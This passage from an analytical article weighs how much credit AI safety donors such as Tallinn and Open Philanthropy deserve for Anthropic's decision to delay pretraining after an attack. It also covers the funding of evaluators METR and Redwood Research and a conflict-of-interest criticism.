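The delay is a real setback for a company that had just sold shares to the public, but it is small compared with the gain from the acceleration. At twice its former speed, Anthropic makes two years of its earlier progress in one year, or about 1.8 years' worth if all progress stops for six weeks. The actual loss is probably smaller, because research continues while pretraining waits. Anthropic chose the length of the delay itself, and no rival has to match it.

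### Did the donors bring this about?

Amodei gives the donors little credit in his explanation. He cites faster progress and the Hugging Face attack, and he dismisses the 2023 pause, which Tallinn had publicly supported. The timing also suggests that the donors had little influence. The letter appeared about two weeks after the attack, and the essay appeared four days after Coxon resigned. Years of grants and open letters had not persuaded the companies to say the same things in 2023.

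The donors' influence is easier to see in the groups that investigated the attack, METR and Redwood Research. Amodei linked to METR's investigation when he described the attack, and he named METR as an example of an evaluator. Beth Barnes founded METR's predecessor in 2022 inside the Alignment Research Center, which appears to have received about $1.5 million in grants recommended by Open Philanthropy that year. Tallinn's fund has also supported METR, and Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research.

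Critics see a conflict of interest here too. The American Conservative points out that Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario Amodei's sister. That is a good reason for evaluators to have other funders and for a regulator, rather than Anthropic, to choose them. But METR was willing to contradict Anthropic about its warning threshold, which is some evidence that the money has not bought favorable reports.

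Without those grants, the attack would still have happened and frightened Anthropic's staff, but the companies might have hired commercial auditors or investigated themselves. The donors had paid for years to train people for this work when hardly anybody was asking for it. Too few people can do it even now, and Barnes says METR has struggled to hire enough researchers even though it has raised the money to pay them.
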